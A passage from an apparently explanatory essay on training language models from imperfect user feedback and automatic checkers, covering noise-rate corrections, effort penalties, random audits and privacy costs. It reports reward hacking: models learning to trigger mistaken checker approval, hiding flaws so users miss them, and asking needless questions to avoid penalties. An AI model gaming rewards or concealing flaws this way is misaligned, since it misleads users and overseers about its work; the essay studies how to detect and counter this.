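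ρ · 1 + (1 − ρ) · (−ρ/(1 − ρ)) = 0

on average, and a good one still earns 1. Unlike inverse propensity weighting, this method corrects for outcomes that the log records wrongly.

The correction doesn't add information. For model C, a recorded failure would count as −10.1, so a few unhappy users would dominate the training data. If ρ is the same for all outputs, the correction also doesn't change which outputs the model prefers, because good outputs already received higher rewards than flawed ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers* that algorithms that compare outputs for the same request and rescale their rewards cancel the correction entirely unless the developer applies it after the rescaling. The correction matters most when ρ differs between the outputs that training compares.

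Users notice code that crashes but often miss a false date in a biography, so their chance of error depends on the kind of flaw. Natarajan and colleagues assume that it depends only on the true label, which would give every flawed output the same chance of passing as a success. If users never notice some kind of flaw, ρ is 1 for that kind, the formula divides by zero, and the log has no information for correcting those errors. The error rates are also hard to obtain. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need to know them the bottleneck of such methods and proposes training without them.

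Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of models trained on the verdicts of automatic checkers that make mistakes. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but errors that the model could learn to trigger sometimes made it collapse. In one experiment, a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's real success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Corrections based on error rates helped when errors depended only on whether the answer was right. One correction failed even with the true error rates when the wrong labels resembled the model's own mistakes, a situation close to that of a user who believes a plausible error. These studies tested programs and judge models, not people, but if users approve answers because they sound confident, a model can similarly learn to trigger mistaken approval.

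Error rates also change as the model improves. In the first section's example, ρ was 0.9, and a new version raised q from 0.6 to 0.7. The old value of ρ gives an estimate of 0.8 if the new version corrected flaws that users would have noticed, but the estimate stays at 0.6 if it corrected flaws that nobody would have noticed. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's. A developer therefore has to estimate ρ separately for each model and kind of flaw, and again after substantial training.

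More data from the same log can't replace independent checks. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that without such checks, a training record looks the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. They then trained a small language model to replace a series of digits, using a checker that looked only at the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of accepted answers and used the results to steer training away from the wrong ones, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct. The experiment shows that auditing a fraction of the successes can be enough, although its audits were always right and its task was artificial, so a real product would need more checking.

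### Penalties for the user's effort

A developer could also reduce the reward when a success took the user extra work. Suppose that a recorded success earns 1, a repaired one earns 0.7 and a recorded failure earns 0. With d at 0.5 and r at 0.8, a flawed output earns an average of

0.5 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.7 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.78

Without the penalty, the flawed output would earn 0.9. The penalty widens the gap between a good output and a flawed one from 0.10 to 0.22, so training discourages flaws much more strongly.

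But the model could also increase its reward by making its flaws harder to notice. If d falls to 0.25, the average reward for a flawed output rises by 0.11 to 0.89, compared with a rise of 0.05 without the penalty. Because the penalty applies only to flaws that users notice, it increases the incentive to hide flaws and the incentive to avoid them by the same factor, 2.2.

Audits can remove the advantage of hiding flaws, but infrequent audits require large penalties. In this example, the average reward is 0.56 when a flaw is noticed and 1 when it isn't. If auditors check one in 20 of the sessions that show no visible user effort and detect 70% of the flaws in them, the penalty for each detected flaw would have to be about 12.6 points to offset the difference. Penalties this large make training erratic, and every false alarm would penalize a good output just as heavily.

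A model can reduce measured effort in other ways that don't help anyone. Cursor's Composer learnt to ask needless questions when questions let it avoid a penalty. Penalising each extra message would instead push a model to guess what the user meant. A model might also write text that is tedious to edit, so that people settle for it. Someone who gives up after one bad answer has made almost no effort, so a developer who counts silence as success would give that session the full reward.

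It is safer to compare user effort with what similar tasks normally require, and to exempt questions the model needed to ask. Developers can also leave effort out of the reward and use it only to choose which sessions to audit, which reduces the reward for manipulating it. The audit will still underrepresent flaws that cause no effort unless some sessions are chosen at random.

### The privacy cost

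The methods that catch silent corrections are the most intrusive. Tracking edits to accepted text requires monitoring a document after the user has finished with the assistant. Counting restarts requires linking a person's chats, and checking whether a customer returned through another channel requires linking accounts. The final document may also contain information the user deliberately kept from the model, such as a patient's name or a salary.

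Software on the user's computer could calculate the edit distance and send only that number. This keeps the text private, but the developer can no longer tell whether the edit repaired a mistake, followed a preference or added new material. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues chose a compromise for OpenHands. They collected statistical data from users who opted in and planned to publish anonymised features of the sessions, but not the code. Other researchers could then check the statistics, but not whether a session rated as a success contained a bug.

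Privacy rules can also limit the choice of annotator. Sun and colleagues left GPT-5 out of their comparison because using it would have meant sending conversations across a border. People who consent to detailed tracking may be more experienced or do less sensitive work than those who don't, so their values of d and r may not apply to everyone.

A random audit intrudes on fewer people than continuous tracking does. In the worked example, auditors read 500 sessions to estimate the quality of 10,000, while tracking would have recorded the later edits in all 10,000. The developer could ask permission for each session, explain what the auditors will see, and delete the material after they have classified it. But if many users refuse, the remaining sessions are no longer a random sample, and the 75% estimate would apply only to the users who agreed.
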